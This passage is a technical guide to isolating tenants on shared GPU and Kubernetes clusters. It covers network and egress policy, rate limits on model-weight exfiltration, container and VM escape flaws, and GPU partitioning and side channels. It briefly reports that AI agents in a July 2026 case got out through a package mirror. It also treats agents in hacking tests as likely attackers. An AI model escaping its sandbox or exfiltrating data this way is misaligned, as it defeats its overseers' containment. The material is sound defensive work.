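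Nanos and colleagues found a provider whose default-deny policy was not working properly. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but ran all tenants on shared nodes, against the advice of vCluster's documentation. The kubelet on every node also had a public address, and the cluster-wide software was at least two years out of date. Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its workloads. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. One of the other tenants was a company selling access to language models, so its customers' prompts were also at risk.

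Administrators also need to restrict who can write network policies. A tenant who can create a NetworkPolicy in her own namespace can add one that allows all traffic, and so can an attacker who takes over her account. Some network plugins offer cluster-wide policies that tenants cannot override.

### The allowed flows of one training namespace

Suppose the researcher with the sixteen-GPU job works in the namespace `training-a`. After the default-deny policy, the operator has to allow five flows.

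| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training pods | Training pods in the same namespace | Coordinating the job |
| Training pods | The cluster's DNS service | Turning names into addresses |
| Training pods | The storage gateway | Reading data, saving checkpoints |
| Training pods | The internal package mirror | Installing software |
| The monitoring system | Training pods, metrics port only | Collecting measurements |

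If the operator leaves DNS off the list of allowed connections, the job fails as soon as it looks up a hostname. The list doesn't let the job reach the internet, another team's namespace, the Kubernetes API or the cloud's metadata service, which can provide credentials. Most training scripts need none of these.

Suppose the researcher then installs a malicious package. Its code can read her data and damage her checkpoints, because her job is allowed to do both. It can also try to attack the storage gateway, the DNS service and the package mirror. It cannot connect to another team's notebook or Ray dashboard, so it cannot exploit a missing login there. Without the policy, it could have reached every pod in the cluster.

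### Traffic outside the policy

Kubernetes network policies cover pods that have their own network addresses. A pod with host networking uses the node's address, so most plugins treat its traffic as coming from the node and ignore policies that select the pod by label. Operators often use host networking for monitoring tools and for training jobs that need the fastest connections. They can forbid it for ordinary tenants and filter traffic from the remaining host-networked pods with a firewall outside the node, which keeps working even if an attacker takes over the node's kernel. Kubernetes also always allows traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, regardless of network policy.

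RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, so the kernel's filters can't block it. InfiniBand, a common network for large training clusters, has its own controls. An administrator divides the network into partitions, each with a key, and devices can communicate only if they belong to the same partition.

Nanos and colleagues found two providers that had set up partitions incorrectly. One had created a new partition but left the default one active, and the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of them belonging to other customers. The other had put the testers' nodes in both a private partition and the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The testers could find 80 nodes, but a basic connection test between their own four nodes failed. In both cases, the testers used standard diagnostic tools and did not report reading any other customer's data. Still, the partitions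 were not isolating tenants, and no Kubernetes policy would have prevented this.

Some providers enforce network rules on a special card instead of in the server's kernel. NVIDIA's BlueField card has its own processors and its own copy of Linux, so its rules can stay in force even if an attacker controls the server. This only works if the server cannot control the card. By default, the server's administrator can control it, and a customer who rents a whole machine is usually the administrator. Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine where the customer had a direct link to the card. To prevent this kind of control, the provider should switch on the card's stricter mode. It should also reinstall the card's software between customers, because wiping the server's disk does not clean the card.

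### Controlling what leaves

Egress rules can stop an attack that has already entered the cluster. ShadowRay 2.0 depended on outgoing connections from infected machines to fetch updates from GitLab every 15 minutes, open command sessions to the attackers' servers, and send mining traffic through port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A rule that allowed all web traffic would have let most of this through.

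An allowlist is stricter because it permits only the listed destinations. Standard Kubernetes network policies can identify outside destinations only by IP address, and large websites change addresses often. Operators therefore usually block direct internet access and make workloads send their requests through a proxy, which checks each site's name against the allowlist and logs the request.

Because the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally identify the site a workload is contacting but not the page. Allowing GitHub for one project therefore allows every project on GitHub, including those the ShadowRay attackers set up. Cloud storage has a similar problem, since a thief can rent a bucket from the victim's provider and copy the weights into it. Operators can keep approved packages on an internal mirror and restrict the storage connection to the organisation's own buckets.

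A workload with no direct internet access may still be able to reach the internet through a shared service. If a DNS service forwards queries to outside servers, a workload can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. A package mirror that fetches files on request is also connected to the internet, and in the July 2026 case OpenAI's agents got out through such a service. Each shared service should have its own short allowlist and should let workloads write to it only if they need to.

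Data can also leave the cluster in an exposed service's replies to outside connections. The ShadowRay attackers read the error messages from their failed jobs on the victims' dashboards and used them to fix their programs. Egress rules would not have stopped this, because the attackers had opened the connections from outside and the cluster was only replying.

For untrusted code, such as an AI agent being tested on hacking tasks, the operator can use a physically separate cluster with its own nodes, control plane and network. Even if the code escapes its container and takes over the whole cluster, there are no weights or production credentials there to steal. The drawback, as with fixed quotas, is that some GPUs stand idle. Any package mirror, login service or administrator account that the two clusters share is still a path between them.

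The last egress control is a limit on outbound transfer speed, which slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but just over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

| What leaves | 10 Gb/s | 100 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 140 GB (70 billion weights, two bytes each) | 1.9 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
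| 35 GB (the same model at half a byte per weight) | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 7.8 hours |

The bottom row shows how a thief can save time by compressing the model first, with some loss of quality. The limit also has to apply to the cluster as a whole. If each of 100 nodes may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send a terabyte in a little over two hours.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The company argued that copying large weights out over a slow connection takes a long time, so its security team has a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block the transfer. It expected eventually to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its system.

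A speed limit only delays data theft, so it depends on somebody watching the traffic, for example through flow logs. It also slows legitimate work. A company has to copy finished weights to the machines that serve them, and the faster route it sets up for this needs especially tight control. A speed limit doesn't protect small secrets such as a cloud access key, which is less than 100 bytes long and would leave in a fraction of a second at any of these speeds.

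## Separating workloads from the host machine

Most network rules fail once a job takes over its node's kernel, and on most platforms a container is the only barrier to that. An operator can make containers much harder to escape with settings that add little overhead, or accept more overhead for a boundary that does not depend on the node's kernel.

### What holds a container in

A Linux container runtime isolates a process by combining several kernel features, each of which limits the process in a different way. *Linux for DevOps, Part 7* (2026), an engineer's guide to securing Linux, lists these limits in the following order: what the process can see, how much of the host's resources it can use, which root privileges it has, which system calls it can make, and which files it can access.

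Just before the researcher's training script starts, the runtime puts it in new Linux namespaces, which give it a separate view of the system. Each namespace covers one part of that view, such as files, processes or the network address. The script cannot name another job's files, so it cannot open them.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a job can use. They stop one job from using up what the others on the node need, but they don't keep data secret, and they normally don't limit GPU memory.

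Capabilities divide the powers of root. One capability lets a process change network settings, for example, and another lets it load new code into the kernel. Runtimes give containers only a few of these by default, so root inside a container is weaker than root on the node.

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and a Linux feature called seccomp restricts which calls a program may make. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* gives the example of `unshare`, a call that creates new namespaces. Attackers needed this call to exploit a 2022 kernel flaw, so a filter that rejected `unshare` blocked the exploit even on unpatched machines. A filter can't protect against flaws in the calls it allows, and a custom filter may break when the application changes. Kubernetes recommends the default filter that comes with the container runtime.

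Mandatory access control adds rules that even root must obey. Ordinary file permissions let a file's owner decide who may read it, and root can ignore them. With AppArmor or SELinux, the two common systems, the administrator sets rules for each program, and the kernel enforces them no matter who runs the program. AppArmor identifies files by their path, and SELinux by a label attached to each file. Under SELinux, a process that escapes its container but keeps a container's label may therefore be unable to open the node's files.

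The newest of these features in Kubernetes is the user namespace. Without one, the kernel treats root inside a container as root on the node, so an attacker who escapes through a badly configured mount has root's powers on the node. A user namespace maps user IDs inside the container to different IDs on the node. Root is always user 0 inside the container, but it might be user 196,608 on the node, with no privileges there. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, the kubelet gives each pod its own range of 65,536 IDs by default, so an escaped process does not own another pod's files.

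Kubernetes (2026) declared user namespaces ready for general use in April, ten years after the first proposal. Each pod still has to opt in by setting `hostUsers: false`. In practice, the feature needs Linux 6.3 or later, and it does not work with the node's own network or with NFS, a common system for sharing files between machines. Training clusters often use both, so many can't turn it on for every pod.

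User namespaces help protect against operators' mistakes and flaws in the runtime, but they can also expose more of the kernel to the container, according to iximiuz Labs, a training site for engineers. A process that is root in its own namespace can configure that namespace's network, which lets it reach kernel code that ordinary users can't. For one kernel flaw in 2026, OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told operators who could not patch to consider stopping unprivileged users from creating user namespaces. An operator can follow both kinds of advice by starting a pod in a user namespace, removing the capabilities it doesn't need, and blocking it from creating further namespaces.

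### One kernel behind every limit

The same kernel enforces all six limits. It keeps a record of each process in kernel memory, including the process's user ID, capabilities and namespaces. An attacker who can write to kernel memory can change that record.

IPv6 Frag Escape (CVE-2026-53362), a flaw published in July 2026, showed how a workload can break out of its container. Red Hat warned in *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) that a user inside a container could become root on the node and bypass SELinux. Zaidi (2026), in *Mitigating IPv6 Frag Escape (CVE-2026-53362) on Rocky Linux 10*, explains that the attack takes control of kernel memory, then uses it to gain root and stop SELinux from denying access. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities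 on 27 August.

The limits are still useful because they reduce the number of kernel flaws an attacker can reach, which lowers the chance of the shared failure in the earlier calculation. Once that failure happens, though, six limits give no more protection than one.

GPU workloads are harder to isolate from the host than a typical web server because their containers have to send commands to the part of the GPU driver that runs in the kernel. Seccomp can block or allow the system call that carries these commands, but it can't inspect most of their contents. A flaw in how the driver handles a command is therefore exposed to any container that has a GPU.

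### Settings that undo the isolation

Many container escapes don't need a flaw at all, because someone has already turned the limits off.

| Setting | What the container gains | Why people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Every capability, with seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux limits removed | Installing drivers, some monitoring tools |
| Host path mount | Files on the node's disk | Model caches, log collection |
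| Host namespaces | The node's network, or a view of its processes | Fast training traffic, debugging |
| Runtime socket | The power to give the container runtime orders | Building container images |
| Extra capabilities | Some of root's powers | Network tools |

The runtime socket is a file that programs use to start containers through the runtime. A container that can write to the socket can start another container with no limits. Access to the socket therefore amounts to root on the node, though it looks harmless in a configuration file.

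Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sort these settings into three levels. Privileged has no restrictions and is for trusted system software. Baseline blocks the known ways for a container to gain extra privileges but lets most ordinary programs run unchanged. Restricted is stricter and breaks some programs.

| | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Host namespaces | Forbidden | Forbidden |
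| Host path mounts, including the runtime socket | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Capabilities | May add only those on a list of 13 | Must drop all; may add back one |
| Seccomp | Must not turn it off explicitly | Must choose a profile |
| Running as root | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Gaining privileges after starting | Allowed | Forbidden |

The difference in the seccomp row matters because a pod that doesn't mention seccomp passes Baseline and, on many clusters, then runs with no seccomp filter. Restricted rejects that pod until its author names a profile.

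Many research images start as root, so they also fail the Restricted policy. The author can change the image or put the pod in a user namespace. Kubernetes waives the rule against root for pods in a user namespace because root in the container has no privileges on the node.

The API server enforces a level when someone creates a pod, but only in namespaces where an administrator has turned enforcement on. iximiuz Labs' *Kubelings*, a set of Kubernetes exercises, points out that a new namespace without the right label defaults silently to the Privileged level. It advises operators to set a cluster-wide default. For a busy namespace, they should first have Kubernetes warn about violations, then fix those, and only then block pods.

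These standards restrict what tenants can request. The platform's own software, including driver installers and network plugins, often needs the Privileged level, so it should run in namespaces where no tenant can create pods. A flaw in that software can defeat every setting in the table.

### NVIDIAScape

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs using hooks that run as root on the node. In May 2025, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz reported that an attacker could take control of one of these hooks. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July, and Wiz described the flaw two days later under the name NVIDIAScape.

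Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the problem to environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. A container image can include its own, and this hook inherited them. Some environment variables determine which code a program loads, so anyone who built an image could make the hook run code from that image as root on the node. The hook should have started with variables that the image couldn't influence.

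A strict pod policy would probably not have caught this. The pod needed only a GPU and an ordinary-looking image, and the Restricted level doesn't inspect the variables inside an image. A firewall would not have helped either. Wiz tells operators to start by patching machines that run images from untrusted or public sources, whether or not those machines are on the internet.

The flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one mode of operation, and it is fixed in 1.17.8. It also affects NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, up to version 25.3.0. Wiz gives 25.3.1 as the last affected version, but NVIDIA supplied the data in the public record, and The Hacker News also lists 25.3.1 as fixed. Administrators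 who could not upgrade at once could switch off the hook.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but that figure doesn't measure how many were in real danger. A company that runs only images it built, on its own machines, is much safer than a GPU cloud that runs any customer's image beside other customers' models. Wiz has a product to sell, but the risk to GPU clouds was real, since its researchers had already used similar container escapes to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

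The toolkit had two earlier serious flaws. CVE-2024-0132, also rated 9.0, allowed a full takeover of the node, and CVE-2025-23359, rated 8.3, bypassed the fix for it. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) classes the latter as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which an attacker can change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Because the toolkit has now had three serious flaws, operators should plan for another. Wiz concluded that containers should never be the only barrier between customers and should be backed by at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine.

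### Stronger boundaries and their costs

Tenants can share nodes, separated only by namespaces and hardened containers. An operator who wants stronger isolation can change what runs underneath the container, or reserve whole machines or clusters for one tenant.

| Arrangement | What tenants still share | GPU support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | Kernel, GPU driver, node | Full | Changing images and settings |
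| gVisor | GPU driver, and a small part of the kernel's functions | Selected drivers and features | Slower system calls, some incompatibility |
| Kata Containers or another microVM | Hypervisor, node | Depends on the product; usually whole GPUs | Memory, start-up time, setup |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, node | Good with whole GPUs | An operating system for each tenant to maintain |
| Dedicated node | Control plane, networks, storage | Full | Idle GPUs |
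| Dedicated cluster | Building, administrators, perhaps login and storage | Full | Idle GPUs and a second control plane |

gVisor, from Google, is what Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls a specialized guest kernel. It is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the few kernel functions it still uses.

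GPUs weaken the isolation that gVisor provides. gVisor can't replace NVIDIA's driver, so it passes the container's GPU commands to the real driver on the node. It forwards only commands it recognises, from driver versions it supports. This blocks some attacks, but a new driver may not work until gVisor supports it. An attacker can still get into the kernel through a flaw in a command that gVisor forwards. According to Kubernetes' documentation, sandboxes of this kind use more computing resources and may not be compatible with GPUs.

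A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual simulated hardware removed, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. Kata Containers runs each pod in its own microVM. For GPU work, the hypervisor normally assigns the whole GPU to the microVM, and the driver runs inside it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver or a start-up hook then controls the microVM's kernel, but must still break through the hypervisor to reach the host. NVIDIA's support for Kata is recent, and Firecracker, Amazon's widely used microVM, was designed for small server programs, so operators should test the exact GPU and network card they plan to use.

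According to the Kubernetes documentation, restricting privileged permissions matters less inside a sandbox, because the workload is isolated from the node's kernel. A researcher who needs root can have it in a microVM at much lower risk.

The overhead of a sandbox depends heavily on the job. Suppose a GPU takes 400 milliseconds for each training step, while the CPU spends 300 milliseconds loading the next batch of data. If the sandbox makes loading take 20% longer, the next batch is ready in 360 milliseconds and the job runs as fast as before. If loading takes 50% longer, the GPU has to wait until 450 milliseconds have passed, which makes every step 12.5% longer. Operators should therefore time real jobs, especially ones that read many small files. A few extra seconds at start-up barely affect a month-long training run, but they delay every response from a service that starts a new sandbox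 for each request.

Reserving a node for one tenant doesn't slow its jobs, but it can leave hardware unused. A tenant that needs three GPUs on an eight-GPU node leaves five idle, which costs $360 to $480 a day at $3 to $4 an hour for each A100. Tenants on reserved nodes also still share the control plane. Microsoft tells customers of its hosted Kubernetes service that when tenants may be hostile, the security boundary is the whole cluster, not the individual node. It advises them to trust only a hypervisor and to use physically isolated clusters.

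In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe how they reserved a group of nodes on the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer so that Slurm would send no ordinary jobs there, then installed Kubernetes on them. One intended use is research on medical records, for which the design has two clusters. The first receives outside requests and forwards approved ones through a proxy to the second, which runs the computation and has no direct public connection.

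Even with reserved nodes, Watson and colleagues had to install the Slingshot extension by Friese and colleagues, because containers on the same Isambard-AI node share its fast network device by default. Any organisation that puts two tenants on one of these nodes would need the same extension, however well it had secured the containers.

### Can a container hold untrusted code?

Security researchers have long argued about whether containers isolate workloads well enough from the host, and the question became urgent in 2026. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes a warning from the security company Depthfirst that "Containers are no longer a security boundary." Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. It argues that AI tools now find flaws and write attacks so quickly that Linux distributions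 can't keep up with patches, and it wants operators to move untrusted workloads to microVMs.

The number overstates the danger to containers, because the kernel's maintainers give an identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs would not let anyone out of a container. Depthfirst also sells AI security tools. Its better evidence is a list of specific flaws, including Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, each of which can let an ordinary user become root on a vulnerable machine. Another company, XBOW, used an AI system to find a flaw in code that originally ran only on IBM mainframes. Few people had examined that code, but a kernel change had made it reachable on ordinary machines. An attacker needs the network administration capability to use the flaw, and the Baseline level does not let a pod add that capability.

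In *Do containers still contain?* (2026), the security engineer who writes as raesene reached a conclusion similar to Depthfirst's. Writing an attack used to take a specialist, but AI tools have made it much easier, so anyone running untrusted images should now assume that an attacker can break out to the node. However, raesene still sees a use for containers elsewhere.

Red Hat has some of the best evidence that containers can hold an attacker. Red Hat (2026) published a test in which Sean Rickerd, one of its marketing managers, ran Copy Fail in a container on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. He became root inside the container in under 30 seconds but could not get out. He said the result might have been different if an administrator had started the pod in the default namespace, where OpenShift's limits are looser.

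Red Hat reported that Rickerd then tried Fragnesia on a vulnerable kernel with three sets of permissions. With the default settings, the container couldn't create the user namespace that the attack needed. It failed again when he allowed the container to run as root. When he applied OpenShift's most permissive policy and turned off seccomp, the container could create the namespace, but SELinux stopped it from setting up the user IDs it needed inside it.

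These tests show that ordinary container settings can stop a real attack on an unpatched kernel, but not that they would stop a different attack or the same one adapted by a skilled person. In the last Fragnesia test, SELinux was still confining the container, whereas Kubernetes' documentation says that privileged mode removes this confinement. A container that was actually in privileged mode might have escaped.

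A few weeks later, Red Hat itself announced IPv6 Frag Escape, which does bypass SELinux. Depthfirst and raesene are therefore more convincing where an attacker can choose what runs. Such an attacker can wait for a flaw that bypasses the settings in use, and a node that can't restart until a month-long job ends may stay vulnerable the whole time.

Hardened containers are still a reasonable choice when the users are colleagues, because a colleague is unlikely to spend weeks attacking the kernel and the organisation could identify one who did. The digital-humanities cluster has even less isolation, since some of its jobs run outside containers. But trusting a colleague doesn't mean trusting all the code in her job, because her script may install a package that she has never read and that anyone could have written.

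### Virtual machines fail too

Several researchers also broke out of virtual machines in 2026, all by exploiting flaws in KVM. Many clouds and microVMs depend on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

The best documented of these vulnerabilities is Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which Hyunwoo Kim found. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM sometimes reused the wrong kind of internal record when tracking a virtual machine's memory. The mistake had been in Linux since August 2010. A public demonstration crashes the host, which stops every other virtual machine on it. Kim says he has an unreleased version that takes full control of the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that he received Google's $250,000 reward.

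An attacker needs root access inside the virtual machine, which anyone who rents one usually has. The host must also allow nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself. Linux developers released fixed versions on 4 July, and an operator who can't patch can block this attack by turning nested virtualization off.

Januscape was the second of three flaws. Kim had published the first, ITScape, which affects machines with ARM processors, in June. The third, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), was in the same part of KVM as Januscape and had been there since July 2020. In *Zapscape*, Kim expects more such flaws and advises operators to set up a lasting process for patching their hypervisors.

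Another researcher, Paulos Yibelo, escaped from a Firecracker microVM at the cloud company Vercel and gained root access to the host. Vercel confirmed the flaw and paid him $50,000. When Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported the case, nobody had published the details or a list of affected versions, so other operators could not tell whether they were vulnerable. Nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

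MicroVM products can introduce their own flaws. Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* describes one in Kata Containers, fixed in version 3.27.0, and attributes it to designs that trust software inside the virtual machine. Edera sells a competing product, but its advice to check what a microVM's host accepts from its guest is sound.

A virtual machine is still a stronger barrier than a container. Researchers found a handful of KVM escapes in 2026 but many more kernel flaws, and a hypervisor exposes less code to attack. Running a container inside a microVM also adds a step for some attackers. Kim notes that an attacker without root in the virtual machine would first need another flaw, such as Dirty Frag, to get it. The two flaws would be in different code, but the host and guest kernels are both Linux, and the same late patch cycle could leave both flaws open.

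Operators can make these escapes harder by running microVMs directly on physical machines with nested virtualization turned off. This is not possible on rented virtual machines, because running a microVM inside one requires nesting. Companies that run microVMs this way depend on their cloud provider to patch the underlying hypervisor.

### Choosing a boundary

The choice should depend on the least trusted code in the job. A trusted employee who runs a stranger's program is running untrusted code.

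| Least trusted code | Example | Minimum boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Code the organisation has written or reviewed | An internal model server | Hardened container on shared nodes |
| Colleagues' code with public packages | A research training job | Hardened container, on nodes without other teams' most valuable weights |
| Code from customers or strangers | A rented notebook, an unknown container image | MicroVM or full virtual machine with its own GPU |
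| Code likely to attack | An AI agent in a hacking test | Virtual machine on a dedicated cluster |

"Hardened" here means the Restricted level, with user namespaces wherever storage and networking allow them. If a job can't meet that level because it needs root or an unusual device, the operator should move it to a microVM or its own node instead of loosening the rules for every job.

The risk also depends on what else is on the machine. A company might accept a stranger's code in a microVM beside routine jobs but refuse to run the same microVM on a node that holds its best model. Reserving nodes for the most valuable weights protects them from future KVM escapes and kernel flaws, provided that those nodes never run anyone else's code.

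## Dividing GPUs between tenants

Reserving a node for one tenant keeps everyone else off it, but few tenants have enough work to fill one. *DeepShare* reports that average use of the GPUs' compute units was 19.8% over a week in a university cluster with 219 GPUs. It also cites figures from Alibaba, where more than 75% of tasks requested less than a tenth of a GPU.

Idle hardware can make a project unaffordable. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, compared a cloud coding service with a model on their company's own four-GPU machine. The local model's total cost was 40.1% lower than the cloud service's when the project shared the GPUs with other work, and 43.8% higher when it reserved them. Reservation therefore made the same work about 2.4 times as expensive. The comparison covers one developer at Taiwanese prices, so the ratio will differ elsewhere,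 but most operators have the same financial reason to share GPUs.

### Six ways to assign a GPU

With time-slicing, the driver lets one program use the whole GPU for a fraction of a second, then switches to the next. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives 250 milliseconds as a common default. Each program has its own address space, so it cannot address another program's memory. But all the programs draw on one pool of memory, and their data stays there between turns, so one tenant can use up the pool and leave the others unable to run.

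NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs up to 48 programs on the GPU at the same time, and the operator can limit each one to a percentage of the compute units. The *Multi-Instance GPU User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes MPS as a service for cooperating programs and warns that it does not isolate errors, so a fault in one tenant's program can end another tenant's job. *DeepShare* uses MPS to put two training jobs on one GPU, which is reasonable among colleagues who can tolerate an occasional crash.

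Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware. It splits the memory into eight slices and the compute units into seven, and combines these into up to seven GPU instances. Each GPU instance has its own share of the cache and its own memory controllers, so a tenant who floods the memory with requests does not slow tenants in other instances. An operator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances, but these share the memory and cache of their GPU instance. Tenants who must be kept apart therefore need separate GPU instances.

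MIG has practical limits too. Dividing a GPU into seven of the smallest instances leaves one memory slice unused. Across eight 80-gigabyte H100s, that wastes 80 gigabytes, one GPU's worth of memory. Programs in MIG instances can't use the direct links between GPUs, so MIG doesn't help large training jobs. It also works only on certain GPU models. NVIDIA's May 2025 list includes the A100, H100, H200 and B200, but not the A6000, A10 or L40.

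NVIDIA's vGPU software gives a virtual machine what looks like its own GPU. Ordinarily, virtual machines take turns using the GPU's compute units, but the software can also give each one its own MIG instance. In a technical brief on the A100, NVIDIA gives a maximum of ten virtual machines per GPU with time-sharing and seven with MIG.

Passthrough gives a virtual machine direct control of an entire GPU, and the driver runs inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor relies on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can read or write. Without the IOMMU, a tenant could use the GPU to copy data from anywhere in the host's memory. The last option is to give one tenant the whole node.

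| Method | Memory | Compute units | Cache and bandwidth | Faults | Still shared with other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, one pool | Whole chip, in turns | Shared | Partly separate; a serious error stops the whole GPU | Driver, host kernel, PCIe link, power |
| MPS | Separate address spaces, one pool | Shared, with optional limits | Shared | Shared | Driver, host kernel, PCIe link, power |
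| MIG | Separate slices | Separate | Separate | Separate for program errors | Driver, host kernel, PCIe link, power |
| vGPU, time-sliced | Separate address spaces | Whole chip, in turns | Shared | Mostly separate | Host part of the driver, hypervisor, PCIe link, power |
| vGPU on MIG | Separate slices | Separate | Separate | Separate for program errors | Host part of the driver, hypervisor, PCIe link, power |
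| Passthrough | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Separate | Hypervisor, the node's power, sometimes links between GPUs |
| Whole node | Whole node | Whole node | Whole node | Separate | Control plane, network, storage |

The PCIe link is the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

The Kubernetes allocation driver that NVIDIA donated to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in March 2026 can share a GPU through either MPS or MIG, Help Net Security reported. Users may not notice which one they are getting. An administrator should treat the choice as a security setting and not let one tenant make it for others.

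### A GPU partition does not contain a container escape

MIG separates work on the GPU, but every job also runs an ordinary program on the node's CPU. If that program runs in a container, it shares the node's kernel with the containers using the other six instances. The kernel also controls which container may open which instance, through permissions on device files. An attacker who escapes from a container to the node can open all seven instances, along with everything else on the machine, even though the hardware partition is still working.

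NVIDIAScape was an escape of this kind, because the flawed hook ran on the node, outside any GPU partition. The driver is another shared component. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer asks whether patching a driver memory error with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 is mandatory on servers with no outside network connection. The customer asks because an attacker would need local access, which every tenant on a shared GPU node has.

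Take a node with eight H100s. An operator who creates seven MIG instances on each can serve 56 tenants.

| Arrangement | Tenants on the node | Others exposed if one GPU's partitions fail | Others exposed if the host is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven MIG instances per GPU | 56 | 6 | 55 |
| One GPU per tenant | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Dedicated node | 1 | 0 | 0 |

More tenants also mean more people who might cause the compromise. Suppose each tenant has a 1% chance each year of running code that escapes to the host, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of a tenant's neighbours does so is then 6.8% with seven neighbours and 42% with 55 (1 − 0.99⁵⁵).

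Putting each MIG instance behind a virtual machine makes an escape harder but does not change the last column, because an attacker who escapes still shares the machine with 55 other tenants. A better use of MIG is to divide a node among one team's jobs, so the team can still keep its GPUs busy, and to give other teams different nodes.

### Leftover data and side channels

Separate address spaces don't cover every place where a GPU keeps data. Each compute unit has a small, fast scratch memory for intermediate results, and on some GPUs nothing cleared it between programs. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf showed in *LeftoverLocals* that a second program could read what the first had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a language model with seven billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct its answer. They also found the leak on Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination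 chips but not on NVIDIA's. Software updates can fix this kind of flaw, which is now mostly of historical interest.

Side channels are harder to remove because they don't involve reading another tenant's data. When two programs share a component, one can slow the other slightly, and the delays carry information. NVIDIA's guide states that each MIG instance has a separate path through the whole memory system, but Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*. All the instances on the chip shared the last level of the GPU's table of recent address translations, and they used it to send data from one instance to another.

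The researchers built a covert channel, which requires both programs to cooperate. This is a realistic threat if a malicious package is running in a job without internet access and the attacker rents another instance on the same GPU. At 30 kilobits per second, roughly the speed they reached, a cloud access key would take a fraction of a second to send, but 140 gigabytes of weights would take over a year. Spying on a tenant whose software doesn't cooperate is harder. They studied NVIDIA's Turing and Ampere generations, which came before the H100, so their result doesn't show whether newer chips have the same gap.

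Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the channels inside the chip, but not necessarily those between chips. *NVBleed* (2025), by Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, describes covert and side channels in NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. A tenant who needs protection even from timing leaks should have a whole node.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from the rows beside it and change their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to alter memory that the hardware never gave them permission to write, which breaks a basic assumption behind every method in the table above.

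GPUHammer was the first such attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks of a 48-gigabyte NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off, and got eight bit flips. A single flip can ruin a model. A 16-bit weight has a five-bit exponent, and changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In one test, one flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%.

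The attacker could tamper with another tenant's model only if both had data in the same memory bank. That can happen with time-slicing, but not when a tenant has the whole GPU or uses MIG, which gives each instance its own memory channels.

Two papers in 2026 showed that the attack was much more serious than previously known. *GPUBreach* describes an attacker flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. This gave the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory and then control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. The usual advice at the time was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two.

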